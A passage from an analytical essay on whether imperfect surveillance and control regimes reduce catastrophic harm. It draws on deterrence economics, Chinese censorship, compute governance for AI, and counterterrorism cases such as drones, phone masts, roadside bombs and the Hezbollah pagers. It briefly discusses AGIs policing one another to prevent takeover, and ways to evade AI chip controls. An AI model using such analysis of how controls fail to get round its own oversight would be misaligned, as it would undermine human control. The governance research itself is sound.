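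They prefer the automatic network. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started an early version called ThinThread. It encrypted information about individuals, which analysts could read only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without these protections. The episode supports the case for decentralization, because one agency could drop the safeguards by itself. It also suggests that governments may not choose the more careful design even when they already have it.

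Advanced nanotechnology would let people build weapons molecule by molecule. As a defense, Peterson and colleagues take up Eric Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a network of defensive machines that watch one another as well as the world. If one machine malfunctioned or broke the rules, the others would immediately act against it. States would develop the design openly and deploy it simultaneously, so that nobody had to trust a single institution.

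The shield would have no headquarters for rebels to capture. But it would still hold what its proposers call an effective monopoly of force, so people who object to coercion would have much the same reason to attack it. The plan also makes the period before deployment dangerous. The first state able to build the machines might attack before the others caught up, and another state, fearing this, could strike even earlier. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

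They want AI to follow the same principle, with many AGIs serving different people and keeping one another in check so that none could take over. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss similar proposals and argue that a community of AGIs might stop one member that went wrong, but would offer little protection if most of them had the same flaw.

Both the shield and the community of AGIs would also need far more secure computers than people use today. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry has grown up on insecure foundations and won't choose to start again. Small companies can neglect security while attackers concentrate on bigger targets, and by the time they grow they can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. Peterson and colleagues expect that even after a catastrophic breach,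 organizations would spend more on familiar methods that don't work. Their alternative therefore depends on a change they consider very difficult.

### Antidotes instead of bans

Bostrom's critic would rely less on watching people and more on inventing defences. A new technology can make an older one less dangerous, as a cheap vaccine would for an engineered virus. If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first. If they draw both together, they always get the antidote in time. The critic concludes that more researchers working faster would make the world safer, and that a government trying to slow dangerous research would often slow the antidotes too.

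This leaves out the time it takes to put an invention to use. An attacker might need to release a virus only once, while defenders might have to vaccinate billions of people, so discovering the virus and the vaccine on the same day would not make anyone safe that day. The critic replies that relative cost is what matters: if a virus costs $5 per infection, a vaccine might need to cost $1 per dose. A low price would help, but making and delivering the doses would still take time.

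The argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote. For Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, the critic suggests making buildings blast-resistant and spreading populations over a much larger area. Rebuilding the world's cities in this way would take decades, but in Bostrom's scenario there might be only days to do it.

### When evasion means failure

All four claims about backfiring could be true and a control regime could still be worth having. They show that some people would get past it, or that more people would try. Whether it fails depends on how much harm those people do compared with what would have happened without it. A simple formula makes the comparison clearer:

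Harm with the regime ÷ harm without it = A × L × D

Here A is the number of attempts with the regime divided by the number without it. L is leakage, the share of forbidden activity the regime fails to stop. D is the average damage per successful attempt with the regime, divided by the average without it. For simplicity, the formula assumes that every attempt would succeed if nobody tried to prevent it. It also leaves out harm the regime does by abusing its power.

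Suppose a regime stops 90% of attempts, so leakage, L, is 0.1. Suppose also that it makes so many enemies that attempts double, and that the attacks that get through are three times as damaging on average. Total harm is then 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 of what it would be without the regime, or 40% lower. If the regime stopped only half of all attempts, the same reactions would make total harm three times what it would be without the regime. We therefore can't tell whether enforcement increases total harm from evidence that it provokes people or makes them more skilled, unless we also estimate leakage.

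Averages can also hide the danger of a single point of failure. A regime that misses 10% of attempts every year has the same average leakage as one that stops everything for nine years and then collapses for a year. But during the collapse attackers would face no resistance, and the public might have few other defences left after relying on the system for so long.

Goertzel and Pitt give one reason to expect most evaders to do limited damage. Information about many very dangerous technologies is public, and there are many terrorist groups, yet these groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt think this is because their members can seldom turn published science into a working system. They admit nobody knows how much protection this provides. Goertzel had earlier imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists who wanted to bring down modern civilization.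 He could not say why such an alliance would form, but he offered it as an example of the risks that might justify an AI Nanny. Terrorists might not need these scientists if AI could supply the missing expertise.

If one successful attack could kill billions, a single evasion might be enough to make the regime fail. But the danger of such an attack is also Bostrom's main reason for wanting the regime, and without it the world would face all the attacks the regime would have stopped. To show that the regime would be worse than none, its opponents have to argue that it would bring the fatal attack closer, or that its own abuses would be as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

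## The case that imperfect enforcement is good enough

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit. He would choose the level of enforcement that minimizes society's total loss, which includes both the harm from crime and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. This usually leaves some crime, because at some point preventing one more burglary costs more than the harm it would cause.

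The third view of global control starts from the same reasoning. A regime succeeds if it makes the forbidden act rarer, slower, smaller or more expensive, and if that benefit outweighs the regime's drawbacks. Most laws work this way. Drivers still speed and people still cheat on their taxes, but few conclude that speed limits and tax inspectors are useless. Stories of successful evasion can mislead because they leave out people who considered an attempt and gave up.

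### When an attempt isn't worth making

Becker assumes that people offend when they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with their time and money. For a regime that tries to stop acts beforehand, we can write the condition like this:

(1 − q)B − C − qS > 0

Here q is the chance that the authorities stop the attempt, B is what the person gains if it succeeds, S is the penalty if they stop him, and C is the cost of trying, including whatever he could have earned by doing something else. He tries if the total is above zero.

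Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of smuggling a banned chemical. With no control regime, each attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds. Everyone would gain more than 1 unit, so they all try. A government then introduces a regime that stops only 30% of attempts, but the precautions smugglers have to take raise the cost of an attempt to 2 units, and the penalty is 10 units.

| People | Gain if they succeed | Expected result under the regime | What they do |
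|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3 | 0.7 × 3 − 2 − 3 = −2.9 | Give up |
| 250 | 6 | 0.7 × 6 − 2 − 3 = −0.8 | Give up |
| 50 | 20 | 0.7 × 20 − 2 − 3 = 9 | Try |

Police stop 15 of the 50 people who try to smuggle, and 35 get through. Successful smuggling has still fallen from 1,000 cases to 35, or by 96.5%, mostly because other would-be smugglers don't try. Anyone who studied only the 50 who tried would conclude that evasion works 70% of the time and would miss this deterrent effect.

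These numbers are invented, and they reflect the reduction in harm only if every success does the same damage. The people with the most to gain may also be the most dangerous. If each of the 50 would do ten times as much damage as any of the others, the regime would reduce total harm by about 76%. That is still a large reduction, but the worst offenders would cause all the remaining harm.

The condition also suggests that a higher chance of getting caught deters more than a harsher penalty. A longer sentence only raises S, while better policing raises the expected penalty and also makes the smuggler less likely to enjoy the gain. For the people who would gain 6, raising q by a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.33, lowers the expected result by 0.48, while raising S by a tenth lowers it by only 0.3. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought certainty mattered more, and later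 research supports them. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin finds far more evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. He suggests this may be partly because offenders also face informal penalties, such as the disapproval of others.

People act on the chance of punishment they think they face, which may differ from the real one. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews a large body of research on crime and concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in what people do. But it also reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance, and that other approaches work at least as well for less money. If so, the 95% fall in attempts in the smuggling example is far too optimistic for most ordinary crime. A real regime might have to rely more on raising C, which can discourage even people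 who never think about the police.

### People who don't fear punishment

The penalty S is effectively zero for someone who expects to die in the attempt, so the condition becomes (1 − q)B > C. Suppose he values success at 1,000 and trying costs him 2. The regime would have to stop more than 99.8% of attempts to deter him. If he did care about a penalty of 10, that figure would fall only to about 98.8%. His indifference to prison therefore matters less than how badly he wants to succeed. Deterring people like him requires something close to the "virtually perfect reliability" that Bostrom demands.

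The US government drew a similar conclusion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy declared that "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." *Deterring Terrorism*, by Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, quotes this line and divides the case against deterrence into three claims: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their political aims far above anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that each claim is either wrong or has different implications from the ones people usually draw.

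Most attacks need more than one person. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, doubt that anything could deter someone as committed as Osama bin Laden. But they describe a terrorist group as a system with many kinds of members and supporters, including wealthy financiers with a lot to lose. Threats that frighten off a financier make an attack harder to mount, even if the attacker ignores them.

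An organization may also care about failure even when its members don't care about dying. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites several groups that were sensitive to operational risk, and concludes that a group probably won't attack if it believes the attack will fail. The Tamil Tigers saved suicide attackers for their most important missions, which fits this conclusion because a group that rations its attackers has a reason not to waste one. A lone member of the apocalyptic residual has no organization to hold him back, and may have no helpers who could be scared off.

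Even against him, an imperfect regime can physically stop some attempts, whatever he thinks of the odds. It can also make an attempt require more money, materials or skill than he can get. The condition treats C as something a sufficiently determined person will accept, but determination can't replace missing resources. A man who would give his life for a nuclear bomb still can't build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

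### Censorship by inconvenience

China's internet censorship is a good test of how much an imperfectly enforced regime can achieve, because millions of people could get round it but most don't. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, has operated since 2003. Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that its gaps are useful to the government. She treats censorship as a tax on information, because people who want something badly enough can still get it if they put up with the added time, expense and annoyance.

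Roberts distinguishes three methods. Fear means threatening people who read or publish forbidden material, friction means making material harder but not impossible to reach, and flooding means burying a subject under irrelevant or distracting posts. Friction raises C slightly, while flooding makes it easier to spend time on something else.

Censorship through fear has a drawback, because people must know about a rule to obey it, and knowing about it may make them curious or angry. Roberts compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, of which censors had deleted only one. The users whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who reached a blocked page when they tried to read an article became more likely to keep looking for information on its topic. The government therefore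 mainly intimidates journalists, activists and entertainers with large audiences, while ordinary readers face little risk but a lot of inconvenience.

In a 2015 survey of city residents that Roberts analysed, only 5% had ever got past the firewall. Many didn't know it existed. Those who had never got past it mostly didn't know how or saw no reason to, and few mentioned fear. Roberts also found that in 2014, when China blocked Twitter but Hong Kong did not, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted there on a given day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China. The block can't explain the whole gap, since mainland users had a popular Chinese alternative and fewer of them read English. Her evidence from weekends avoids that problem. Censors employ fewer moderators then, so posts survive longer, and discussion of sensitive weekend events also lasts longer.

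Friction also has a political effect even when it doesn't stop everyone. The people who get past the firewall tend to be young, politically aware and able to read English. Roberts argues that friction separates these sceptics from the wider public they would need for a political movement. Because there are few of them, the authorities can also watch and threaten them more easily.

Friction-based censorship is weakest when people suddenly want information badly. Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel of friction" in APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. During a crisis, or after an abrupt ban such as the blocking of Instagram in 2014, people who had tolerated the inconvenience may decide to get around it. A government can respond with flooding, but it can't control when a crisis happens.

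### Free access for students in Beijing

If inconvenience keeps people behind the firewall, they should get past it once doing so is easy. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on students at two Beijing universities. They recruited 1,807 in late 2015 and set aside 331 who already paid for a way round the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable service that took less than a minute to set up. They also chose a random two-thirds to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news.

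Among the 313 students who received free access to the uncensored service without encouragement, only 55% ever activated it. Missed messages don't explain the low rate, because 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video site in the same way activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the uncensored service hardly used it. Fewer than 5% of the active users, or about six of the original 313 students, regularly read foreign news sites.

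The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but more than half of that went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang couldn't see what the students read there. They found that time on foreign sites was no higher when there was more politically sensitive news, so the students probably weren't using foreign sites to follow it.

The encouragement came in two stages. For two months, newsletters told students about foreign news outlets and how their coverage differed from China's, with almost no effect. Then Chen and Yang ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find only by visiting the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the service went from spending almost no time there to 5.6 minutes a week. Many kept reading for more than a year after the payments stopped, and when the free subscription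 ended, 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew it. Fear can't have been the main obstacle, since $2.50 would hardly persuade somebody who was afraid of the police. Students seem not to have realized how much they would value foreign news.

The students who read uncensored news came to trust the government less and were more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. What they learned spread slowly. When one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Using these results in a simple model, Chen and Yang calculated that the government could let many more students have free access without losing control of what most of them knew, as long as few wanted to read uncensored news. But if every student also received the encouragement, the whole student population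 would become informed.

This evidence may not carry over to weapons control, because idle curiosity is a much weaker motive than commitment to a cause. For most of the students, B was so small that a minute's effort outweighed it, and a few dollars were enough to change their minds. A militant who has spent years planning an attack won't give up over a minor inconvenience. The Chinese government also has to worry about students reading the *New York Times* only if very large numbers do, whereas one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon could cause a disaster. The firewall is therefore strong evidence that small obstacles can deter large numbers of half-interested people, but weak evidence about the few who remain.

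### Controlling scarce inputs

Controlling a scarce input can make it harder for determined people to do something dangerous, too. If they all need the same rare material or machine, a regime can watch its supply and leave most of the population alone. This is why nuclear controls concentrate on uranium and plutonium. These controls don't depend on identifying people with hostile motives or on deterring them.

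Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known version of this argument for AI. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are public, but compute comes from physical chips. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make these chips easier to control:

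- Large clusters of AI chips are detectable, since the data centres that house them are hard to hide.
- Whoever holds a chip can exclude other people from using it.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure how much computing each one can do.
- Very few companies can design and make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them.

Such a regime could also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for training most kinds of model at 10²⁶ operations. Renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. Rules with such a high threshold affect a handful of large companies and give few others a reason to resent them.

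Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which gives regulators a convenient place to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which must already identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies know from their billing records who is using a lot of compute. Heim and colleagues think the companies could probably also tell, without reading any private code or data, whether a customer was training a large model. They could then refuse service to customers who broke the rules. This would work only if many countries joined, because developers could otherwise move to one with looser rules.

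The comparison with uranium is limited because a bomb has to contain its uranium, whereas a copied model works without the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a shortage gives people a reason to get round it. In the short term, they may smuggle chips, buy slightly weaker ones that the rules don't cover or rent computing power abroad. In the longer term, a country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeded, the original suppliers would lose their influence over it. Restrictions also add to the already strong incentive to find algorithms that need less compute.

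Even without deliberate evasion, these controls weaken as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues expected the most advanced models to keep needing more compute, so regulators could keep monitoring the leading developers. But a model doesn't have to be the most advanced to be dangerous. If a model with a certain level of ability can help somebody design a virus, people will be able to reach that level after some years on computers nobody is monitoring. Some specialized models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, under a thousandth of the main threshold in the executive order.

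Controls on chips would therefore mostly delay a given danger. Sastry and colleagues want governments and companies to use the delay to develop defences with the powerful computers they can still control. If a control delayed a dangerous model by five years and researchers used that time to prepare vaccines, the world would be less vulnerable when people eventually got round the control. Without such preparation, those people would do the same damage five years later.

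## Can armed groups adapt faster than those who watch them?

A control that only delays its targets is more useful if they adapt slowly. Armed groups have strong reasons to adapt quickly, since members who don't may be dead or in prison within months. But hiding makes an organization harder to run.

### What secrecy costs

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro asks how terrorist leaders control their members and whether governments can exploit the tools they use. A leader who wants his followers to hit the right target, spend money honestly and stop when told has to send messages, hold meetings and check up on people, all of which leave traces that the police can find. If he does less of this, he is safer, but his orders arrive late and his followers do more of what they like.

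Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, found that groups seldom manage to escape this problem by admitting only true believers and writing nothing down. They read 90 memoirs by people who had belonged to terrorist organizations since 1880. In 57 of them, members' differing aims caused serious problems, and 65 described at least three levels of authority. In 25, leaders kept track of members in ways that could have helped the authorities catch them. Such tracking was probably more common than this, because few people mention paperwork in their memoirs.

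Shapiro and Siegel think leaders have good reasons to take the risk of keeping records. An attack can fail through bad luck or laziness, and a leader can tell which only by comparing many operations. He can't easily dismiss poor performers because so few people are willing to join. Leaders also get killed, and their successors need to know whom to trust. Al-Qaeda's military commander, for example, wrote to an explosives expert who had taken 75,000 rupees for his family's tickets, booked seats for 40,000 and kept the rest. In 1986 French police found a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA in a chair factory, and Spanish and French police used them to plan damaging raids. A year later the French arrested one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organization.

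Osama bin Laden went further than most in giving up speed for safety. He spent his last years in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and relied on couriers for his messages. US forces killed him there in May 2011 and took his files. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (Loidolt 2022) examines more than 400 of the Arabic documents, which show how slowly al-Qaeda's leadership worked by then. In March 2010 the head of its North African branch asked what to do about a truce offered by Mauritania, and bin Laden still had no answer in October. The Yemeni branch waited months for guidance, which reached it by way of Somalia. In 2009, when it had trouble reaching the leadership, the same branch had organized a kidnapping on its own and botched it.

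Bin Laden accepted delays for the sake of security. In October 2010 he told his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, to deal with the rest of the organization through one or two emissaries who should visit rarely, "even if that leads to the delay of some of the work". His own couriers kept him hidden for years, but American intelligence eventually found his house by tracking one of them.

The dilemma matters less as a group gets smaller. Five people who live together hardly need to message each other, and someone who acts alone has no followers to control. A technology that let one person do what now takes an organization would therefore take away one of a control regime's main advantages.

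### Al-Qaeda and the drones

The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2004 and greatly increased them from 2008. Al-Qaeda's leaders understood the danger early. In March 2006 one of them, Sheikh Saeed, told bin Laden that the group could work efficiently or take every precaution, but not both. For the next few years they mostly chose efficiency. They met Taliban delegations, and in 2009 Saeed ran an intensive leadership course.

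Al-Qaeda formally cut back on meetings and messages only in mid-2010, about two years after the campaign of strikes intensified. By then, the strikes had killed many people it couldn't replace. The section that planned attacks on the West suffered first. One of its heads described himself as "not competent", and bin Laden agreed, but the lieutenant responsible for replacing him could think of nobody suitable. Bin Laden did not order everyone out of the tribal areas until January 2011, and some men still refused to go, saying they would rather die than be arrested.

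Al-Qaeda's leaders knew how to make themselves safer long before they did it, and then had trouble getting their followers to comply. How fast a group adapts depends on its discipline as well as its ingenuity.

The leadership kept some control. In 2010 it sent a German member with 15 militants to attack Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, exchanged a captive ambassador for a ransom and prepared a plot against oil tankers. Some of its problems with disobedient members predated the restrictions, and money was short. Loidolt concludes that the strikes clearly reduced the quality of al-Qaeda's staff and slowed its work, but finds mixed evidence on whether they weakened its leaders' control. His documents come mostly from senior leaders and end in May 2011.

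Asfandyar Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, compares two periods of the US campaign against al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban. From 2004 to 2007, both groups expanded their bases, recruited widely and made useful alliances. From 2008 to 2014, they lost bases and many of their members deserted. Mir attributes the change to the United States' more detailed knowledge of the population in which the fighters were hiding and its improved ability to act on leads before they were out of date.

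Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area. In the year before the programme, the area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month, so attacks fell by roughly half. The strikes did too little direct damage to explain this. Much of the fall came from fear, because fighters who expected a strike at any moment could hardly travel or communicate, and they stopped trusting one another. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir reports that surviving members he interviewed described desertions and a shortage of people. When recruits did turn up, the groups suspected them of spying.

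In other words, countermeasures did much of the programme's work. The fighters' efforts to stay alive kept them from fighting.

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) seems to find the opposite. It compares terrorist groups' attacks after drone strikes that killed a leader with their attacks after strikes that missed. This is close to a natural experiment because a miss is often due to chance. In three of the six months after a hit, groups carried out between 47.7% and 70.3% more attacks than after a miss. This would make sense if the leaders had been restraining their followers.

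Both results can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose a group would carry out 20 attacks a month with no drones overhead, 8 after a near miss and 12 after its leader's death. Killing the leader then increases attacks by 50% compared with missing him, but the programme as a whole still reduces them by 40% compared with having no drones. Rigterink's comparison can't measure the effect of fear, because the groups whose leaders survived were also living under the drones. If she is right, surveillance may have done more to reduce attacks than killing leaders did.

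Other countries might not be able to copy the campaign. Pakistani intelligence secretly gave the CIA extensive help, and the drones flew from nearby bases. In Yemen, according to Mir, the United States lacked both sustained aerial surveillance and a capable local partner until 2013, and it struggled to find its targets.

### Whether mobile phones help rebels or governments

Mobile phones both ease and worsen the terrorist's dilemma. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* explains that phones let leaders coordinate attacks and monitor the rank and file, but also give the government more conversations to intercept. Civilians with phones can also inform on the rebels.

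Phones help rebels act together, but they also help people who support the government, and rebels have disagreed about which effect is stronger. The Taliban ordered phone companies in Afghanistan to switch off their masts at night so that villagers could not call in tips, and destroyed masts to enforce the order. The country's largest operator often had to turn masts on and off at the request of local commanders. In Iraq, insurgents attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and in 2005 an Iraqi official reported that they were threatening companies for putting up masts too slowly. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, trace this difference to the competing effects of phones.

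In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) tested the effect of mobile phone coverage on attacks in Iraq, where coverage grew from under 10% of the population in early 2004 to most of the country five years later. Using the locations and starting dates of 2,416 masts and records of 168,730 attacks, they compared each month's change in the number of masts with the next month's change in attacks across 63 districts. A typical increase of about two masts predicted 1.1 fewer attacks, or 10% of the monthly average.

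The obvious worry is that companies built masts where they expected violence to fall anyway. Shapiro and Weidmann therefore also compared masts that brought coverage to new places with masts that only added capacity where phones already worked. For each kind they took the number of attacks in the 120 days before and after the mast went live, and then calculated:

Effect of new coverage = (after − before, new coverage) − (after − before, extra capacity)

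Attacks fell much more around the masts with new coverage than around the others, whereas they should have fallen around both kinds if companies were simply good at predicting peace. The difference was about 0.67 attacks every fifteen days when "new" meant that at least half the area had lacked a signal. Shapiro and Weidmann put the reduction at about 40% of average violence in such areas. Under the strictest definition, at least 90% new coverage, the result is no longer statistically significant.

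They think the main reason was tips from civilians. Intercepted calls should have helped the army catch important insurgents across a wide region, whereas tips should also have reduced attacks near the new mast, and attacks there did fall. The effect was largest in Sunni districts, where informing in person was most dangerous. Their evidence is indirect because the records of tips and intercepts are secret.

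The insurgents adapted somewhat. Roadside bombings fell around new masts, but mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from farther away, did not fall and may have increased. Attacks also fell just outside the new coverage area, so the insurgents had not simply shifted their attacks nearby. At district level the effect faded after about two months. Insurgents may have learned to cope by then, but the data can't show whether they did.

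*Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that mobile phone coverage made violence more likely in Africa. The study divided the continent into 10,674 squares about 55 km across and checked whether those with coverage in 2007 had more armed conflict in 2008, allowing for population, wealth, terrain, earlier conflict and distance from the capital. For an otherwise average square, coverage raised the chance of at least one violent event from about 1% to 1.5%. Models that also allowed for differences between countries gave increases of one to three percentage points.

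Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that part of this increase comes from better reporting. The African data rely largely on news stories, and journalists are more likely to hear about a killing where there are phones. Shapiro and Weidmann calculate that this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result, but they think the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. Pierskalla and Hollenbach point out that the effect was weaker far from capitals, whereas a reporting bias should have made it stronger there. Bailard (2015) later studied ethnic groups instead of squares on a map, and found only mixed support for two explanations of how phones affect conflict.

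The two studies are easier to reconcile if the effect of phones depends on whether government forces can act on a villager's call. In Iraq an informer could reach an army with helicopters and a tip line with an advertising budget of nearly $10 million. Many African governments had no force that could arrive in time, so phones helped rebels coordinate at little added risk. This would also explain why the Taliban feared phones, although nobody has measured whether their night closures worked. In Afghanistan, violence influenced where and when companies built masts, so Shapiro and Weidmann could not separate cause from effect.

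### The contest over roadside bombs

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents began attacking American convoys with homemade bombs, many of which cost less than a few hundred dollars. The army's first vehicles had little armour, and soldiers bolted scrap metal onto them. Over the next decade the two sides answered each other's moves many times:

1. The Americans added armour, and the insurgents built more powerful bombs.
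2. The Americans jammed the signals that set bombs off, and the insurgents changed to other ways of setting them off.
3. From 2007, the Americans shipped in thousands of heavily armoured trucks, often at more than half a million dollars each. These saved many lives, but some were too big for Afghanistan's roads, so the Pentagon bought a lighter model.
4. The Americans put more effort into finding the people who paid for, built and planted the bombs. The insurgents recruited replacements, though skilled bomb-makers were harder to replace than the men who dug the holes.

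The Pentagon set up an organization to defeat the bombs and gave it about $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. The armoured trucks cost over $40 billion more. The insurgents spent far less, and roadside bombs remained the biggest killer of American troops in both wars.

But the average bomb also caused fewer casualties. In 2003 nearly every bomb injured or killed someone in the coalition, and by 2007 the insurgents needed several for each casualty. American deaths from bombs in Iraq peaked that year and then fell steeply. Technology explains only part of the fall, since the United States had also sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. In Afghanistan, where no such political change took place, deaths from bombs climbed until 2010 even though troops had the same equipment and years of experience.

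This fits the evidence from the phone masts. A mast cost between $50,000 and $200,000, much less than an armoured truck, and new coverage reduced the number of bombs insurgents tried to use. Expensive equipment helped soldiers survive bombs, but help from local people could stop an attack much earlier. If people resented a worldwide regime, it might receive very few tips even with excellent sensors.

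### Whether Snowden taught terrorists to hide

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists thousands of secret documents about American and British surveillance. Intelligence chiefs in both countries said that terrorists had studied the news and changed how they communicated. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, later claimed that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

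Snowden's disclosures could have helped terrorists by teaching them something new or by embarrassing technology companies into encrypting everyone's messages. The second effect is easier to believe. Several large companies strengthened their encryption over the next three years, and anyone who used their products benefited, including terrorists who knew nothing about the disclosures.

Evidence for the first effect is weaker. Two private security companies examined it in 2014 and disagreed. One pointed to new encryption programs that jihadist groups had released within months of the disclosures. The other replied that such programs had existed since 2007 and that the groups' interest in encryption had not noticeably changed. Neither company had access to the intelligence agencies' data, and the agencies have published no figures on the targets they lost.

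Bin Laden's files support parts of both arguments. They show al-Qaeda's leaders worrying about surveillance, avoiding electronic communication and trying to send an encrypted message to Somalia, all several years before Snowden's leaks. They also show that published secrets can matter. Shortly before bin Laden ordered the evacuation of the tribal areas in January 2011, he received annotated excerpts from journalist Bob Woodward's book *Obama's Wars*, which described American drone surveillance there. But he had also been receiving reports about the drone strikes for years, so the book was at most one of several reasons for the order.

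A worldwide control regime would always face this problem. To guard against abuse, its citizens would need documents explaining how it worked, and some of its targets would read them too.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Hamas's attack on southern Israel killed about 1,200 people, and its fighters took 251 hostages. Gaza was among the most closely watched places in the world. Two years earlier, Israel had finished a barrier around it, with cameras, radar and underground sensors, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Evasion only partly explains the attack's success.

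Hamas did hide a lot before its attack on 7 October 2023. It told only a small circle the date, and it let Israel believe that it cared more about Gaza's economy than about war. On the morning of the attack, it also disabled cameras and remote-controlled guns along the barrier.

Yet Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before. Officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed her concern. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual training. The Israeli army's own investigation, published in February 2025, found that the army had badly misjudged Hamas, believing the group had no interest in a full-scale war.

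Of the five steps of control, observation worked fairly well until the last hours, but the decision about what the evidence meant went badly wrong. AI that read every report might have connected the plan to the exercise, but someone would still have had to believe the warning, and people would soon have started ignoring a system that raised the alarm at every Hamas exercise.

### Hezbollah's pagers

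In Lebanon, Hezbollah responded to Israeli surveillance by turning to older technology. Israel had been killing Hezbollah's commanders, and in February 2024 the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members and their families to give up their mobile phones, which he called deadly informers. The group relied increasingly on pagers, which seemed much harder to track.

Israeli intelligence had foreseen this and had used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside. The pagers blew up almost simultaneously on 17 September 2024, and many of the group's hand-held radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed about 40 people, including two children, and injured more than 3,000. Hezbollah's communications were in chaos, and on 27 September Israel killed Nasrallah in an air strike.

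Giving up phones was a reasonable countermeasure to the threat Hezbollah had in mind. But an organization with thousands of members has to buy new equipment in bulk, which gave its enemy one supply chain to attack instead of thousands of separate phones. Police have exploited the same weakness in encrypted phones sold to criminals. The operation also took years to prepare and could work only once. Armed groups now have reason to suspect their suppliers, which will make later purchases slower and more expensive even when nobody has tampered with the equipment.

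### AI and cheap drones

The drone studies stop in 2014 and the phone studies earlier, so they cover neither modern AI nor the cheap drones that armed groups now fly. The wars in Gaza and Myanmar give some idea of what has changed.

Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that the army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and had accepted that about one in ten would be marked by mistake. Gaza is small, closed and constantly watched by drones, so few places could be easier to search. Hamas still held living hostages there for two years. Israeli troops rescued only eight alive, and Hamas released the last 20 living hostages under a ceasefire agreement in October 2025. The surveillance may have been better than the number of rescues suggests, since Israel sometimes had a good idea where hostages were but feared that a rescue attempt would kill them. Even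 so, Hamas survived as an organization, though Gaza's population suffered terribly in the war.

In late 2023 an alliance of rebel groups in Myanmar used large numbers of cheap drones to help overrun army bases across the north of the country. The army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment, and in 2025 it recaptured several important towns. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped it. The rebels' advantage lasted about a year before the army, which had more money, caught up.

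AI may shorten these cycles of adaptation for both sides. It can help an army notice when a group changes its habits, and help a group without experts copy what others have learned. It helps much less when a leader's men ignore his instructions, which was al-Qaeda's problem in 2010.

### What would settle the question

Asking who adapts faster can be misleading, because the slower side may still gain from the contest. Suppose a group needs g months to find and adopt a countermeasure to each new defence, and the authorities then need w months to introduce another. Let a be the group's level of activity while it is exposed and b its level once it has adapted, both as shares of normal. Its average activity is then:

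(g × a + w × b) ÷ (g + w)

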